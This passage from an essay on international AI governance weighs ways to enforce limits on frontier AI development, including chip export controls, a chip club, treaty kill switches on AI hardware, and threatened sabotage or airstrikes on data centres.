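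The main objection is that years of chip controls have already pushed China to build its own supply. Once it has good enough chips, threatening to cut off foreign ones will have little effect, and inspectors will find it harder to count what China makes. China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, so lifting the controls would not end that effort, but it might make it less urgent. The controls haven't prevented modest cooperation. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel while the controls were in force, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw value in the resulting working groups. A limit on frontier training would require much more of China than the channel does.

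A chip club would also need a way to punish the United States, which controls much of the supply chain. China could threaten to withhold minerals. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold chipmaking machines and chips, but both depend on American protection.

The offer would be most convincing if the United States made it before China had good alternatives and specified what China must do to get and keep the chips.

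### Disabling a forbidden project

Some proposals would make punishment unnecessary by letting members stop a violation directly. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which include "kill switches" that could disable chips. In a version Finke describes, members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. This would work faster than sanctions, but a government would have to let its rivals switch off computers that might also run its hospitals or banks. A rival could misuse the switch in a crisis, and hackers might steal the keys.

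Others propose sabotage or force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, first through cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

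*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) questions whether a treaty on superintelligence would need such extreme enforcement. If leaders understood that a race was likely to cause a war, fear of that war might be enough to stop them from racing. This is the stag hunt again, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back too. The argument fails if one leader thinks that the danger is exaggerated or that a secret project could win before anyone noticed.

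Attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent. The attacker could also struggle to identify its target, because a site training a forbidden model can look much like one serving ordinary customers. The United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and a government that feared losing control of AI might feel it had even less time to check.
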